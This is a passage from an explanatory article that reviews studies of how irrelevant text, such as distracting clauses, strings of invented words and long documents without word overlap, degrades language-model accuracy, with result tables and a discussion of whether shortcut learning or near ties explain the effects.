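Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release the problems with irrelevant clauses, so Qu and Gomes (2026) wrote new ones for *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, along with two controls of the same length. One control put the same numbers in a harmless description, and the other contained no numbers. The table shows how many points each model lost when it reasoned step by step.

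| Model | Harmless, no numbers | Harmless, same numbers | Distracting clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 |

Extra words alone barely hurt performance. An unneeded number hurt it somewhat, and a number that seemed to require a calculation hurt it much more. These results are better evidence for a shortcut than the original test, because the controls separate the cue's effect from that of the extra length.

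Llama lost 17 points and GPT-4o lost 32, but the two tests aren't equally hard, so the smaller loss may not be progress. Gemma 2 9B lost 57 points on the original test and 30 on the new one. All three models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

Qu and Gomes also looked for the source of the error inside Llama. They took problems that the model solved with the harmless clause but not with the distracting one, and copied its internal activity from the first version into the second, one layer at a time. In the early layers, this fully restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36 of 80 it had little effect, so the model had apparently selected the wrong calculation by then. Doubling the output of 134 attention heads in the layers before that point corrected 51% of the failures. Doubling the output of about as many random heads elsewhere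 corrected 19%, which suggests that some of the wrong answers were easy to correct.

### Ten thousand tokens of invented words

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) used text that, unlike the clause about small kiwis, clearly wasn't part of the problem. They generated strings of three to eight random letters, such as "cfkywa" and "pufozu", filtered out common English words, and joined the strings into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. They placed these texts before questions from four tests: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; GPQA; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions; and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts.

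A model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. The researchers therefore asked each question 20 times on its own and twice after each of the ten texts. For question i, the change is

Δ_i = accuracy after the invented words − accuracy without them

They then calculated two measures over all N questions:

- **Instability** is the mean absolute change, (1/N)·Σ|Δ_i|. It counts gains and losses alike.
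- **Worst-tail degradation** is the mean loss among the 10% of questions with the lowest Δ_i.

A made-up test with four questions shows why the average isn't enough.

| Question | Without invented words | With invented words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | −50 |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | +40 |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The average doesn't change, but instability is (50 + 40 + 10 + 0)/4 = 25 points. Ten per cent of four questions rounds up to one question, so worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

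Both measures would be above zero even if the invented words had no effect. If a model gets a question right half the time, chance alone will make its scores on two sets of 20 attempts differ by about 12.5 points on average. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by repeatedly drawing both sets from the answers given without invented words, and subtracted it from the measured values. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, for example, the measured instability was 4.6 points and the noise was 2.2, so they report an instability of 2.4 points.

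These are the corrected results for GPQA. Every column except the first is in percentage points. The models used no reasoning, or as little as their settings allowed.

| Model | Accuracy without invented words | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.0% | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4% | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
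| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3% | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.5% | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

GPT-5.5's average changed by at most 0.9 points on each of the four tests, and its instability and worst-tail degradation were highest on GPQA. Gemini had the highest instability in the study, at 13.6, and Mistral had the highest worst-tail degradation, at 53.2. Gemini is a poor example of a problem hidden by the average, because its average also rose by 8.5 points. Mistral is a better example on SimpleQA, where its average fell by only 1.8 points while its score on the worst tenth of the questions fell by 51.6.

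GPQA supplied only 190 questions, so the worst tenth is 19 questions and Mistral's figure is imprecise. The researchers also chose the worst questions using half of the attempts and measured the loss on the other half. That loss was 61.7 points, with a 95% interval from 40.0 to 74.8, so the large loss isn't just a result of picking unlucky questions.

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Two models' lists of the 50 worst-affected MMLU-Pro questions shared about eight questions, compared with about five expected by chance. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because each model's changes were fairly repeatable. A developer therefore can't find the vulnerable questions by testing a different model.

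Some of the changes were on very easy questions. When asked to compute 22/2 + 9, GPT-5.4 began its answer with "19" both with and without the invented words. Without them, it correctly calculated 11 + 9 as 20 in its explanation and switched to the right option, but with them it wrote that 11 + 9 is 19. The invented words helped on another question, which asked which vowel lacks a vertical axis of symmetry. GPT-5.4 had chosen Z, which isn't a vowel, but it correctly chose E after the invented words were added.

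### Length, type of text and reasoning

Even ten tokens of invented words caused some instability. For GPT-5.4, worst-tail degradation kept rising up to 10,000 tokens, while for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100 tokens. Longer texts also affected different questions than shorter ones did. GPT-5.4's changes after 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with its changes after 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those after 10,000.

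Real text had similar effects. Zhang and colleagues tried random tokens, web pages and a conversation in which GPT-5.4 had answered 20 other questions from the same test. The conversation caused the most instability on MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, perhaps because it most resembled the task. Invented words caused the largest tail losses on MMLU-Pro but the smallest on SimpleQA. The different kinds of text affected some of the same questions, with average correlations of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

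Reasoning reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. GPT-5.4 improved sharply when its reasoning effort went from none to low, but going from medium to high didn't reduce its tail losses further. So the figures in the GPQA table probably overstate the risk for people who use these models with reasoning turned on.

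Instruction tuning seems to make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues followed Olmo 3 7B, an open model, through its training and found that instability rose considerably during instruction tuning, although accuracy changed little. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B also became less stable after their developers trained them further. Gemma's worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points, even as its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 78.5%.

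### Shortcut or near tie

Invented words can't be a spurious feature in the usual sense, because they didn't accompany right answers in training. A simpler explanation is that the model was nearly undecided between two answers, so the extra text was enough to change which one it gave. Suppose the text shifts the log-odds of a right answer by 1 in either direction. A question the model gets right 50% of the time would move to 27% or 73%, while one it gets right 98% of the time would move only to 95% or 99%.

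On this account, accuracy should change most on questions where the model was already unsure. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty as s(1 − s), where s is the accuracy without the invented words, so it is 0.25 when the model is right half the time and 0 when it is always right or always wrong. They used separate attempts to estimate uncertainty and the change in accuracy, and found a correlation of 0.21 between uncertainty and the squared change. Because of noise, even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only about 0.43, so the link is stronger than 0.21 suggests. Uncertainty and ambiguous wording hardly predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall.

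The correlation was also 0.21 for changes in log-odds, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because probabilities have more room to move on uncertain questions. A simulation that applied an equal shift to every question produced almost no correlation, but the shift was small and always in the same direction. Larger shifts that varied in direction would be a fairer test of the near-tie explanation.

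Near ties can't be the whole explanation, because the changes were too consistent. If each text pushed the answer in a random direction, the pushes would mostly cancel over ten texts. But when the researchers split the attempts in half at random, the changes in one half predicted those in the other, with an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. So a long stretch of nonsense pushes a given model's answer to a given question in a fairly constant direction. Shorter replies might explain this for GPT-5.4, whose average reply on MMLU-Pro shrank from 142 to 129 tokens, but GPT-4.1 was also unstable, and its replies grew slightly.

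The nonsense could still make a model switch between a shortcut and a better rule on some questions, but the experiment can't show this because it doesn't identify which rule produced either answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of shortcut learning, though it is good evidence that irrelevant text matters.

### Finding a sentence without matching words

Tests of long documents can isolate a cue more directly. Some hide a sentence in a long document, such as one about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, and ask a question about it. The question usually shares words with the hidden sentence, so a model can find the sentence by matching words, much as the networks tested on HANS judged entailment by word overlap.

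In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi and colleagues removed most of the word overlap between the question and the hidden sentence that answers it. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an example in which the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

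GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly in short texts and 69.7% in texts of 32,000 tokens. *NoLiMa* also reports that 11 models fell below half of their short-text scores at that length. Since the models did well on short texts, they could usually make the connection once they had found the sentence. The reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored below 50% on longer texts, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

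*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives scores for two small open models on NoLiMa and on QA-1, a more conventional question-answering test.

| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
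| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

Length alone therefore doesn't make these models fail. But the two tests differ in more than word overlap, so the gap between them doesn't isolate how much the models rely on overlap. Measuring that would require asking about the same hidden sentence in the same document, once with a question that shares its words and once with a question that doesn't.

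The paper's proposed remedy uses the question to adjust how the model represents positions in the text. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. This suggests the model had been failing partly because it didn't find a sentence it could have used.

Irrelevant passages also do more harm when they resemble the question. *UNREAL* (2026) reports an experiment on NoLiMa in which the passage with the answer was always present. Adding passages that a search method picked for the question lowered scores more than adding the same number of random passages, and the difference grew as more were added. This suggests that the content of the added passages affects scores, not just their number, as with the distracting clauses in the maths problems.

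A model can answer correctly without finding the relevant sentence, by guessing the character's name. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) therefore adapts NoLiMa so that models must also cite the sentence that supports their answer, in texts of up to a million characters. Some versions add a second relevant sentence that contradicts general knowledge, to also test whether a model follows the document or its memory.
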